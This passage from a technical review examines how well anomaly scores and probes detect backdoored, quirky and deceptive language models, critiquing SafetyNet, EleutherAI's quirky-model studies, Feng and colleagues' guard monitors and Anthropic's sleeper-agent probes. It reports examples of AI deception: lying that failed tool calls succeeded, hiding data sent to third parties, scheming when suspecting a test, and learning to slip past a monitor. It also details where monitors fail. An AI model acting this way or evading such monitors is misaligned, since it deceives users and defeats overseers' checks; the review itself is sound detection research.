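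The code result, an AUROC of 100% with a detection rate of 78.8%, is much harder to make sense of. With an AUROC of 100%, a threshold that missed a fifth of the harmful inputs would lie above all the normal scores, and lowering it slightly would have caught the rest without flagging any normal inputs. But the researchers set their thresholds only 2 standard deviations above the normal average on one dataset and 0.5 on the other, and one would expect some normal inputs to score that high. The AUROC also can't have been calculated from yes-or-no flags instead of scores, because a detection rate of 78.8% would then limit it to 89.4%, even with no false positives. The AUROC and the detection rate probably describe different scores.

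The autoencoder's errors suggest that its score barely separated harmful inputs from normal ones on the code data. The average reconstruction error was 0.400 for harmful inputs and 0.391 for normal ones, a gap of 0.009, compared with 0.179 on the tag data. A small gap can still allow good detection if the errors vary little. But on Gemma the gap was −0.002, meaning that harmful inputs had slightly lower errors on average. The autoencoder therefore can't have ranked every harmful input above every normal one, so a perfect AUROC for Gemma must have come from one of the other detectors.

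The paper's text also contradicts its tables on the code data. Chaudhary and Barez write in the limitations section that all methods had less than 38% accuracy, and in the appendix that SafetyNet had 0 to 24%. The tables give SafetyNet 78.8 to 86.1%. The 38% figure is slightly too low even for the other methods, since one of them reached 38.4% on Llama-3.

Other figures disagree as well. The share of harmful inputs caught by the principal-components detector on Llama-3's attention patterns is given as 34%, 19% and 97% in different places. For the autoencoder on Llama-2's activations, the first version gives a detection rate of 1.00 and an AUROC of 0.91. A table in the revised version gives 0.23 and 0.39 for what appears to be the same test, while a caption a few pages later gives 99.9%. Some of these numbers may come from different runs, since part of the appendix uses layer 8 of Llama-3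 although the procedure for choosing layers picked layer 13. Readers can't tell which figures are reliable, so it would be unwise to put much weight on any single one.

### How many normal inputs four detectors would flag

The thresholds allow a rough estimate of the missing false positive rates. Suppose each detector flags a share $f$ of normal inputs and the four scores are independent. The vote passes a normal input only if all four detectors pass it, so it flags a share

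$$F = 1 - (1-f)^4$$

If the scores are also normally distributed, a threshold of 2 standard deviations gives $f$ = 2.3% and $F$ = 9%. At 0.5 standard deviations, $f$ = 31% and $F$ = 77%.

Real scores are unlikely to be independent, since all four detectors use the same data and would often flag the same odd inputs. In general, the vote's false positive rate is at least that of its worst detector and at most the sum of all four rates. That range is 2.3% to 9.1% with thresholds at 2 standard deviations, and 31% to 100% with thresholds at 0.5. On Llama-3's activations, the four detectors had implied rates of 22% to 48%. If they were independent, the vote's rate would have been 81%. The implied rate was 68%, so their false positives overlapped a little.

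The same calculation gives a baseline for the detection rates. If harmful inputs had the same scores as normal ones, four independent detectors would still flag 9% of them at the higher threshold and 77% at the lower. The detection rates reported for the code data are close to these baselines, at 0 to 24% in the paper's text and 78.8 to 86.1% in its tables.

One possible explanation is that the researchers first ran the code data with the higher threshold, then lowered it and updated the tables but not the text. If so, the detectors could hardly distinguish the code backdoor from ordinary code in either run, and the detection rate rose almost entirely because they flagged more prompts of both kinds. This guess assumes that the lower threshold was the one for the code data, and it conflicts with the reported AUROC of 100%. The share of normal code prompts that SafetyNet flagged would show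 whether the guess is right.

The comparison with rival methods has the same gap. Beatrix, a detector first developed for images, caught 0.2 to 0.7% of harmful inputs on the tag data and 2 to 6% on the code data. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch about 5% of the harmful ones, so Beatrix's results on the tag data suggest that its threshold was set where almost no input could cross it. CROW, designed to remove backdoors by making a model's layers more consistent with one another, caught 2.3 to 38.4% on the code data. SafetyNet may well be better than both, but detection rates show this only if all the methods flag the same share of normal inputs.

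### Choices that used harmful examples

Chaudhary and Barez fitted SafetyNet's detectors using only normal inputs, but they used backdoored samples to choose the layer, so the method is only partly unsupervised, although they describe it as unsupervised. For each model, they compared the attention patterns of normal and backdoored samples at every layer using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They then worked with a layer where the two kinds of sample differed clearly, such as layer 15 for Llama-2 and layer 21 for Qwen.

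Someone monitoring an untested model would have no backdoored samples to compare when choosing a layer, and the BERT experiments showed that detection can depend heavily on that choice. SafetyNet's results are therefore closer to what the detectors could achieve with a well-chosen layer than to what a user should expect.

The thresholds raise a similar problem. A user might reasonably choose 2 standard deviations before seeing any harmful inputs. But they would probably choose 2 for one kind of prompt and 0.5 for another only after learning that 2 missed too much, which requires labelled harmful inputs. A rule that doesn't need them, such as flagging a fixed share of held-out trusted inputs, would apply equally to both datasets.

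The main detectors in the revised version also use attention patterns, whereas most other studies of these scores use hidden-layer activations. An attention pattern records where each token gets its information from, but not what that information is. A distinctive tag can make the pattern unusual by attracting a lot of attention from later tokens, but a changed digit in a date may not. The strong results on the tag data are therefore only indirect evidence about how well autoencoders and Mahalanobis distance work on activations. The appendix does report activation results, but only for the two Llama models.

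Attention patterns also have a practical drawback. A pattern has one weight for each pair of tokens, so its size grows with the length of the prompt, but an autoencoder or a covariance matrix needs inputs of a fixed size. The researchers filtered their inputs by length, which is fine in an experiment, but a deployed monitor would need some way to handle the prompts that the filter excludes. Long prompts may also produce quite different scores.

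Chaudhary and Barez offer three explanations for why the code backdoor is harder to detect. The code samples are longer (more than 150 tokens, compared with 50 to 60 for the tag data), secure and insecure code look much alike, and "2024" differs very little from "2023". The last two seem plausible, and both would keep the change in the model's internal state small. Chaudhary and Barez also suggest that the backdoor may have learned to hide its malicious behaviour in the activations. But nothing in its ordinary training rewards hiding, and the small difference between inputs is enough to explain the small difference between scores.

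The signal may also be present in parts of the model that these detectors were not applied to. Anthropic found that a year trigger can leave a large trace in the middle-layer activations of a different model, so a reconstruction gap of 0.009 is weak evidence that the backdoor is stealthy.

### The case for accepting false alarms

SafetyNet's design favours detection over avoiding false alarms. The authors defend this by comparing SafetyNet to monitoring in nuclear power and aviation, where operators watch for dangerous conditions in real time. They are concerned about rare but catastrophic failures that testing might not reveal. If one missed case could be a disaster and a false alarm requires only a second look, it makes sense to accept many false alarms for each extra case caught.

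This is a sound argument for a low threshold, but how low depends on what happens to a flagged input. A developer who sends flagged prompts to a slower automatic check might accept a false positive rate of 20%. One who blocks them would not, and human reviewers could not keep up with 20% of a popular chatbot's traffic, and hardly any of the prompts they reviewed would be harmful. The argument also sets no limit on how low the threshold should go, since it would equally justify flagging every input, which would not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. To judge whether SafetyNet's trade is a good one, a developer needs to know how many extra false alarms come with each extra detection. On Llama-2's attention patterns, the implied trade was about 20 percentage points more false positives for 4 points more detection. On Llama-3's activations, the vote did not increase detection.

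### Changing the trigger tokens

Anomaly scores can pick up on differences unrelated to the harmful behaviour, such as an odd string in the prompt. Chaudhary and Barez wanted to rule this out, so they intervened on individual tokens to see which ones affected the output. They replaced a token's internal values with either zeros or the average of the other tokens' values, at layer 1 and at layers 9 to 12.

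One of SafetyNet's triggers was the string "CalatheaOrnata", a houseplant's name written as one word. In Llama-2, attention was unusually strong on a token "a" inside the trigger, but four harmless prompts showed no such spike. Replacing the "a" made little difference at layer 1 but a large one in the middle layers, where zeroing trigger tokens changed the model's *logits* (the raw scores it converts into probabilities for the next token) by more than 200. SafetyNet concludes that the patterns its detectors find are causally linked to the harmful output.

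A change of 200 is suspiciously large, since a change of just 20 in the difference between two tokens' logits multiplies the odds between them by almost half a billion. The figure may be a total over many tokens, or zeroing may have put the model into a state that no real prompt produces. Replacing a token with the average of the others is gentler, so it is probably the better test, though it can still disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the backdoor.

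The experiments support the idea that the trigger acts in the middle layers, which agrees with Anthropic's findings on the code model, but they are weaker evidence for the detectors. A trigger is by definition the part of the prompt that switches on the behaviour, so removing its influence should change the output whether or not the attention spike plays any role. A more direct test would leave the trigger in place and replace only the attention pattern at the layer SafetyNet reads with the pattern from a matching normal prompt. If the model then answered normally, the detector would be measuring part of the mechanism behind the backdoor. If it still produced the harmful text, the spike would be a side effect of the trigger, and another backdoor might work without it.

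## Why do the scores work on some models and tasks and fail on others?

Researchers have to run the same detector on many hidden behaviours to find out why it succeeds on some and fails on others. EleutherAI did this with quirky models, which Mallen and colleagues introduced in 2023. A quirky model answers yes-or-no questions as accurately as it can when the prompt names Alice, but follows a faulty rule when the prompt names Bob.

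In one task, the model answers questions such as "Does Alice think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" The correct answer is no. Bob says yes to any city east of Greenwich, so the model answers yes when the question is about Bob. Bob is still right about Tokyo, which is north and east, and Lima, which is neither. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 34 + 21 = 65. In the sentiment task, he calls a product review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

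Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 tasks of this kind and fine-tuned eight base models on each. The fine-tuned models resemble backdoored models with "Bob" as the trigger, but the output that "Bob" triggers is always an ordinary yes or no, and it is often correct.

The detector was fitted only on Alice prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested on the hardest quarter. Harder questions involved smaller cities in the geography tasks and larger numbers in the arithmetic tasks. This split imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions. The AUROC compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, so a change that affects all hard questions equally may not lower it, but it could still push the scores of Alice's hard questions over a threshold chosen on easy ones.

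The detector used the Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of truth probes, which gave one number per layer. With the best kinds of probe, its AUROC averaged about 0.95 and was close to 1 on most tasks. It did worse on three tasks, about regional capitals, book authors and science questions, where one of those kinds of probe gave AUROCs between about 0.8 and 0.9. On these three tasks, the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob.

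### Varying the names

A detector could separate the two groups in this test perfectly by the name alone, without measuring anything about how the model reached its answer. Every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice" and no Bob prompt did. The trusted variance is therefore close to zero along any direction of activation space that encodes only the name. Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so changing the name produces a large distance.

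EleutherAI removed this shortcut by replacing the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the last twelve names from each group. Every test name was therefore new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated Bob. The model had seen all 32 names in fine-tuning, so it could have learned which group each belonged to.

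Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions on Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, using Mahalanobis distance on activations. The extra names made detection no better on any task except modular addition, and much worse on many tasks. The original detector on probe outputs also did worse. EleutherAI had expected it to keep working, because the outputs of a probe trained to detect whether a statement is true should not depend on who is answering. Evidently the probe outputs also carried some information about the name.

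The earlier average of 0.95 therefore partly measured how well the detector recognised a word. The same concern applies to a backdoor with a fixed tag.

Varying the names does not settle what the remaining signal is. One check is to split the test questions by whether Alice and Bob give the same answer. A detector that responded only to wrong answers would have an AUROC near 0.5 on questions like the one about Tokyo, where Bob is right. In the results of Johnston and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on those questions than on the others:

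| Model | All questions | Alice and Bob agree | Alice and Bob disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |

This may mean the detector is working as intended. A mechanistic anomaly detector is supposed to catch right answers that a model reached in an unusual way, and Bob says yes to Tokyo for the wrong reason, because it lies in the east. Alternatively, the activations may record which group the name belongs to, and the detector may pick that up whether or not it affects how the model handles the question. The split doesn't show which explanation is correct.

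Modular addition on Mistral supports the second reading. Johnston and colleagues list it among the tasks on which fine-tuning failed to produce quirky behaviour, because the model started to overfit before it had learned to answer differently for Bob. Yet in EleutherAI's results, Mahalanobis distance separated Bob prompts from Alice prompts on that task with an AUROC of 1.000. Since the model's behaviour hardly differed between the two, the detector was probably responding to the names. A good control would be to mention a Bob-like name in an Alice question where it doesn't affect the answer, and see whether the score rises.

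### The same detectors on Mistral and Llama

EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral and set Llama 3.1 8B aside to check them later. The table gives AUROCs for scores combined across all layers. The first column gives the average over models for one of the two best kinds of probe in the original experiment with fixed names. The Mistral columns come from EleutherAI and the Llama columns from Johnston and colleagues. Quantum entropy is an offline score, explained below.

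| Task | Fixed names, probe outputs | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Llama, Mahalanobis | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | – | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |
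| Hemisphere | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.517 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| City population | – | 1.000 | 0.491 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Implication between sentences | 0.994 | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Sentiment | 1.00 | 0.687 | 0.541 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.83 | 0.595 | 0.365 | 0.637 | 0.386 |

On Llama, Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect on the five arithmetic tasks, with an average score of 0.993, but no better than guessing on the other five, with an average of 0.489. The overall average of 0.741 is therefore not typical of any task. It also includes three tasks on which Llama did not properly learn the quirk. Excluding them raises the average to 0.857, but five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic.

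The Mistral column averages 0.871, the figure EleutherAI reported, but Johnston and colleagues report 0.816 for the same model and score without explaining the difference. They may have handled layers differently, since their task-by-task results for this detector list single layers but no combined score. Llama's average is lower than both figures, at 0.712 on the nine tasks with results for both models.

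Two models from different developers are too few to show whether more capable models are harder to monitor. Johnston and colleagues raise that possibility because Llama was the better of the two at most of these tasks, and they point out that it would reverse the trend Bai and colleagues found, in which harmful requests were easier to detect in larger models. The comparison does show that success on one model is poor evidence of success on another of similar size. EleutherAI saw something similar with image classifiers. Mahalanobis distance detected images altered to fool an ordinary classifier with an AUROC of about 0.8, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such alterations.

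### Using the whole batch

The best detector in both models used quantum entropy, an offline score computed on the unlabelled test inputs together. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, designed it for outliers that look normal individually. When a group of these outliers deviate in the same direction, they increase the data's variance in that direction, and the score gives extra weight to directions with excess variance.

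Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, adapted the score to find poisoned images in a training set, and Johnston and colleagues modified their version. It starts by rescaling each test activation so that the trusted data would have variance 1 in every direction:

$$z = S^{-1/2}(x - m), \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^T$$

Here $m$ and $S$ are the trusted mean and covariance, and $C$ describes how the $n$ test activations vary around the trusted mean after rescaling. If the test inputs resembled the trusted ones, $C$ would be close to the identity matrix $I$. The score is

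$$\tau(x) = \frac{z^T Q z}{\operatorname{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(C - I)}{\lVert C\rVert - 1}\right)$$

where $\lVert C\rVert$ is the largest variance of the test data in any direction. The matrix exponential keeps the principal directions of $C$ and gives a direction with variance $\lambda$ the weight $\exp(\alpha(\lambda-1)/(\lVert C\rVert-1))$. With $\alpha = 0$, all directions have equal weight and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared shift along the single direction of greatest excess variance.

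Hayase and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with no excess. In one test, an attacker had added 250 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones. Removing the 375 images with the highest scores left 69 poisoned images with $\alpha = 0$, 97 with the top direction alone and 30 with $\alpha = 4$.

The extra weight can make triggers much easier to detect in high dimensions. In the earlier calculation with 4,096 dimensions, a trigger had to shift an activation by about 16.5 standard deviations to stand out in the Mahalanobis distance. With the quantum entropy score at $\alpha = 4$, a shift of about 2.6 standard deviations is enough if the top direction of $C$ coincides with the trigger's direction and no other direction has excess variance.

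The gains on quirky models varied by model and task. The average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Most of Mistral's improvement came from the sentiment and implication tasks. On Llama, AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.789 on the sentiment task but stayed close to chance on the city population task.

These tests also suited the method in two ways. EleutherAI notes that Bob has a single strategy within each task, so his prompts plausibly share one anomalous direction. Bob prompts were also common in the test set, whereas Hayase and colleagues had assumed that anomalies would be rare. Suppose anomalous inputs shift by five standard deviations in a shared direction. The variance in that direction rises from 1 to 13.5 if they are half of the batch, but only to 1.025 if they are one in a thousand. With 100,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, chance produces directions with a variance of about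 1.45, so when anomalies are that rare the score would mostly emphasise the wrong directions.

Ordinary differences between trusted and test inputs would also interfere with the scores. When EleutherAI plotted activations from a middle layer of Mistral on the city population task, the first principal direction separated Bob's questions from Alice's, and the second separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones. If Bob's questions had been rare, question difficulty could have contributed more excess variance than the difference between Bob and Alice.

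### Other ways of describing activations

If Mahalanobis distance failed because activations are not Gaussian, a more flexible model of normal activations should do better. Johnston and colleagues tried several such models. The *local outlier factor* compares the density of trusted points around a new activation with the density around its nearest neighbours, so it does not assume a single centre. A *normalising flow* is an invertible network that maps activations to a simple known distribution. They also scored sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, using an SAE trained on the Llama model before it became quirky.

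| Detector on Llama 3.1 8B | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.762 |
| Number of SAE features never active in the trusted set | 0.737 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance on SAE features | 0.729 |
| Mahalanobis distance after a normalising flow | 0.737 |
| Probability density under the normalising flow | 0.581 |

These scores are nearly equal, except for the flow's own density. EleutherAI thinks the density did badly because fine-tuning, or the format of the prompts, had moved activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. When the researchers fitted a new mean and covariance to the flow's outputs, the results matched those on raw activations task by task. This surprised them, because the flow should have changed the shape of the data considerably.

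The methods also tended to succeed and fail together. Across combinations of task and layer, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the count of new SAE features. Johnston and colleagues take this to suggest that most detectors using activations draw the same distinctions. The correlations don't establish this, because two detectors with an AUROC of 0.75 could still rank individual questions quite differently. But if Mahalanobis distance failed only because it describes normal activations poorly, at least one of the other methods should have worked on the tasks where it failed.

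*Attribution* features gave more independent results, which had a correlation of only 0.60 with those from Mahalanobis distance on activations. These features estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one replaced the output of an attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention step) with its average. They did worse than activations overall but better on some tasks. On the implication task with Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.908 on attribution features and 0.568 on activations. On the sentiment task, its AUROC on attribution features was 0.404.

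EleutherAI's attempts to combine activations with the other set of features did not help. On Mistral, activations alone averaged 0.871. Joining the two sets of features into one vector gave 0.850, and averaging the two anomaly scores gave 0.843.

The results on individual tasks suggest that each combination depended mostly on one of its two inputs. The joined vector came within 0.01 of the result for activations alone on seven of nine tasks, probably because thousands of activation coordinates outnumbered a few dozen attention heads. The averaged score came within about 0.03 of the result for attribution alone on seven of nine, perhaps because the attribution scores varied over a wider range. Putting both scores on a common scale first, as DAN does with its layers, might therefore work better. The possible gain is modest, though, since choosing the better of the two for each task, which requires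 knowing the answers, would give an average of only 0.909.

### How far apart the two groups are

What did predict success was the distance between Alice's and Bob's activations. EleutherAI measured it at each layer with

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average activations for Alice and Bob on the test questions, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the test activations together. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, adds up the variance of every coordinate. A separation of 0.01 means that the distance between the averages is a tenth of the overall spread.

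Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Between those values, AUROC rises with separation along an S-shaped curve. Llama had less separation than Mistral, which fits its lower AUROCs.

The Gaussian approximation used earlier for Gemma gives a curve with much the same shape. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates with equal variance and the groups are of equal size:

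| Separation | Shift in standard deviations | Predicted AUROC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 11.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 20.5 | 0.999 |

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the close match is partly luck. But it shows why the scores should go from failing to working fairly abruptly. Below a separation of 0.01, variation in unrelated directions hides the shift between Alice and Bob.

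Separation, which uses the trace, mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary a lot, while Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to directions in which they vary little. A small shift in a low-variance direction could therefore give a high AUROC with almost no separation. This may explain the three layers of Mistral, on city population, subtraction and addition, where EleutherAI found that detection worked fairly well despite low separation. Finding only three suggests that most of Bob's detectable effects were in high-variance directions.

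Separation is a shallow explanation. Detectors can be expected to work when the groups are far apart, and separation does not explain why fine-tuning pushed them apart in one model and not in the other. It also cannot be used to predict whether a detector will work, because computing it requires examples of Bob's behaviour. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no such examples and tried the variance of the model's outputs, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in separation between models and tasks.

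### Weakly learned quirks

Llama may have been less quirky. To check, EleutherAI measured how much better each model predicted Alice's answers than Bob's on Alice prompts, and the reverse on Bob prompts. It then took the smaller of the two differences. A negative value means that the model failed to learn to imitate at least one character. Llama had negative values on the hemisphere, implication and SciQ tasks, so the detectors had little or no anomalous behaviour to find. (The paper's list of tasks Llama failed to learn leaves out implication.) Low detection scores on these three tasks are therefore weak evidence against the detectors.

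On city population and sentiment, Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob, but Mahalanobis distance still had AUROCs of 0.491 and 0.541. Llama was less confident than Mistral in its answers on the tasks outside arithmetic, and it leaned more towards the truth on Bob prompts. A weaker quirk might well change the activations less. But EleutherAI describes Llama's behaviour as "unambiguously quirky", and longer training would probably not have strengthened the quirk, because the researchers had already trained each model until it began to overfit.

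Across tasks, stronger quirks tended to be easier to detect on Llama, but the correlation was weaker on Mistral. The scores easily detected the modular addition quirk on Mistral even though the model had barely learned it, but they struggled to detect the sentiment quirk even though it was learned well.

### When the trusted answers are all "yes"

SciQ had a separate problem. Johnston and colleagues report that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The detector therefore learned normal processing almost entirely from questions with the answer "true" and was tested almost entirely on questions with the answer "false".

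In this situation, Bob's mistakes can look more normal than Alice's correct answers. When the two disagree about a hard question, Alice nearly always says "false" and Bob says "true", which is what the trusted set contains. A detector sensitive to the answer would then give Alice the higher anomaly score. This seems to have happened on Mistral. On the SciQ questions where they disagree, EleutherAI reports an AUROC of 0.419 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.195 for a version restricted to the leading principal directions. One attribution-based detector had an AUROC of 0.079, so it ranked the questions almost perfectly in the wrong order. Quantum entropy reached 0.881 on the same questions, which suggests the activations still contained a usable signal.

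The same imbalance does not always cause failure. In the city population task, the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and "false" for all her hard ones, because difficulty depended on the size of the city. Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of 1.000 on Mistral, presumably because the gap between Alice's and Bob's activations was large enough to outweigh the change in the answers. An unrepresentative trusted set therefore hurts detection most when the signal is already weak.

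### Sentiment and late decisions

The failure on the sentiment task is the hardest to explain, because Llama learned this quirk strongly, yet Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor both performed close to chance. Keenan and colleagues found a similar result with a trigger that Gemma had to infer from a biography.

Before testing sparse autoencoders, EleutherAI raised the possibility that the model works out both Alice's and Bob's answers for every prompt and chooses between them at the end. The sentiment task suits this approach because a model has to register a review's positive words to judge it anyway, so both rules can use the same intermediate results. Most of the activations would then be alike whichever name the prompt contained, except for a small signal about which answer to give.

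Some evidence suggests that the models choose between Alice's and Bob's answers in their late layers. Mallen and colleagues found that final-layer activations on Bob's hard questions still contained the correct answer. Given correct labels, a probe could read it with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's hard questions. To find the part of Mistral that switches between the two characters, EleutherAI copied internal values from Bob prompts into matching Alice prompts. In several tasks, the switch depended heavily on a connection between the feed-forward steps of the last two layers.

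Plots of Mistral's activations on the sentiment task are also consistent with this explanation. At layer 16, EleutherAI saw no separation between Alice and Bob prompts, but questions on which Alice and Bob agree were partly separate from those on which they disagree. The activations could already have contained information about both answers at that layer. The partial separation could also reflect the sentiment of the reviews, because Bob's rule gives wrong answers mostly on negative ones.

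Detection could still work if the choice came late. The late connection mattered in the city population and hemisphere tasks, among others, and detection was easy in both on Mistral. If the model handled the question in much the same way for both characters in those tasks, the detectors were probably picking up its record of which group the name belonged to. A detector can find that record when it is large compared with the other variation in the prompts. Reviews vary a lot in length, subject and wording, which may be why the record was harder to find in the sentiment task than in short questions about cities.

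### Setting the work aside

The *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that used only activations. EleutherAI had hoped that attribution, a mechanistic method meant to use information beyond the activations themselves, would do better. By its second update, it had tried a wide range of detectors and had few ideas for better ones.

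EleutherAI gave the most weight to the Llama results, which it thought suggest that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect. Weak quirks explained some of the failures, but not all. The group gave the work a lower priority and said it might return to it if it found a compelling and significantly new approach.

Johnston and colleagues were slightly more positive about uses where a missed case does little harm, such as flagging suspicious training examples for review. They cautioned that their tasks were simple and artificial. Performance varied so much between tasks that they would not predict how well a detector will do on a realistic one, and they recommended testing it on a benchmark close to its intended use.

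## Have the scores been shown to detect deception?

A quirky model gives wrong answers because it has learned a faulty rule, and Johnston and colleagues distinguish this from intentional deception. Studies of deception use the word for four different things: a backdoor that a trigger switches on, a false answer that the prompt told the model to give, a model trained to escape monitoring, and concealment during a role or task, as when a model acting as a stock trader hides that it used inside information.

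Almost everything known about using Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error to detect deception comes from work on backdoors and quirks. No published study appears to have applied either score to the activations of a model that was lying on instruction or concealing something without a planted trigger. Researchers have studied those cases with supervised probes, or by comparing the activations behind honest and deceptive answers. Models trained to evade activation detectors can sharply lower individual scores. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) finds no single kind of detector robust enough against such models, though Chaudhary and Barez report that their combination of detectors held up better.

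### When is a model deceiving strategically?

Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. The paper adapts a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone, and an opossum plays dead by reflex when threatened. Unlike them, a poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because she acts on what she expects her opponent to believe and would play differently if she expected the bluff to fail.

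It is hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it is planning to deceive or has only learned a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The rewards favoured some nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might just have picked up the habit of describing them that way. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

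By this standard, a backdoored model may not be deceiving anyone. Writing insecure code on seeing "2024" could be a conditioned response, like the opossum's. Instructed lies are also ambiguous, because a model told to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, in which case its false answer is not a lie.

These distinctions matter because a reflex and a plan may have little in common inside the model, so a detector could catch one and miss the other. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and so cannot properly test any detector for it. This applies to anomaly scores too, because measuring how well they work requires deceptive examples even though fitting them does not.

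### A partial test of Mahalanobis distance

Feng and colleagues come closest to testing the scores on deception without a trigger. Three of their seven test sets involve deception. In the "missing tools" set, the assistant pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call succeeded. For example, it tells the user that it added "buy groceries" to a to-do list after the function returned an error. In the "hidden tool use" set, it hides actions from the user, such as sending private data to a third party. In the "scheming" set, its written reasoning shows that it suspects it is being tested, and it changes its behaviour to pursue a harmful long-term plan.

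The guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, were not trained on any of these failures. Feng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each guard model's last-layer activations on safe conversations, and added a weighted Mahalanobis distance to the guard's score. They used the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar kinds of harm. The table gives detection rates at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations. In each cell, the first figure is for the guard alone and the second includes the distance.

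| Guard model built on | Missing tools | Hidden tool use | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.4% → 15.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6% → 2.7% | 2.8% → 8.5% | 37.1% → 47.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.4% → 1.3% | 3.1% → 5.2% | 42.0% → 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.9% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 35.8% → 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% → 0.5% | 0.1% → 1.1% | 19.1% → 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.6% → 3.6% | 0.0% → 0.4% | 24.8% → 43.4% |

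The monitors missed nearly all the lies about tools, often doing no better than random flagging. The distance helped more with scheming, raising detection by 6 to 19 percentage points on four of the models but making little difference on the other two. Feng and colleagues report the distance only in combination with the guard's score, so it is unclear how well it would detect deception alone.

The larger problem is that the activations come from the guard model, which reads the conversation afterward. A scheming transcript would have received the same score if a person had written it. The test therefore measures how unusual the guard model's activations are when it reads deceptive text, and doesn't show whether the deceiving model's own activations are unusual.

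The improvement also depended on the guard's training on labelled examples of harm. When Feng and colleagues instead took the last-token activations from Gemma 2 9B before its guard training, the combined monitor caught 37.3% of the scheming conversations, almost the same as the guard alone.

### Supervised probes on sleeper agents

Supervised probes have a much better record. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used just two short texts to build a probe for the code model with the year trigger. In both texts, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted one text's middle-layer activation from the other's to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, although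 the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code.

The choice of question made little difference. Questions with a plain factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The probe found nothing in the same kind of model without a backdoor.

A random direction can do this well only if the two groups of activations are far apart. Suppose their averages differ by a vector $\Delta$, and activations within each group have covariance $\Sigma$ in $d$ dimensions. Along a random direction, the gap between the averages is typically about $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d}$. The best of 1,000 directions should have a gap about 3.24 times the typical one. For Gaussian data, an AUROC of 0.953 requires a gap of 2.37 standard deviations. The dimension cancels out, leaving

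$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)} \approx \left(\frac{2.37}{3.24}\right)^2 \approx 0.54$$

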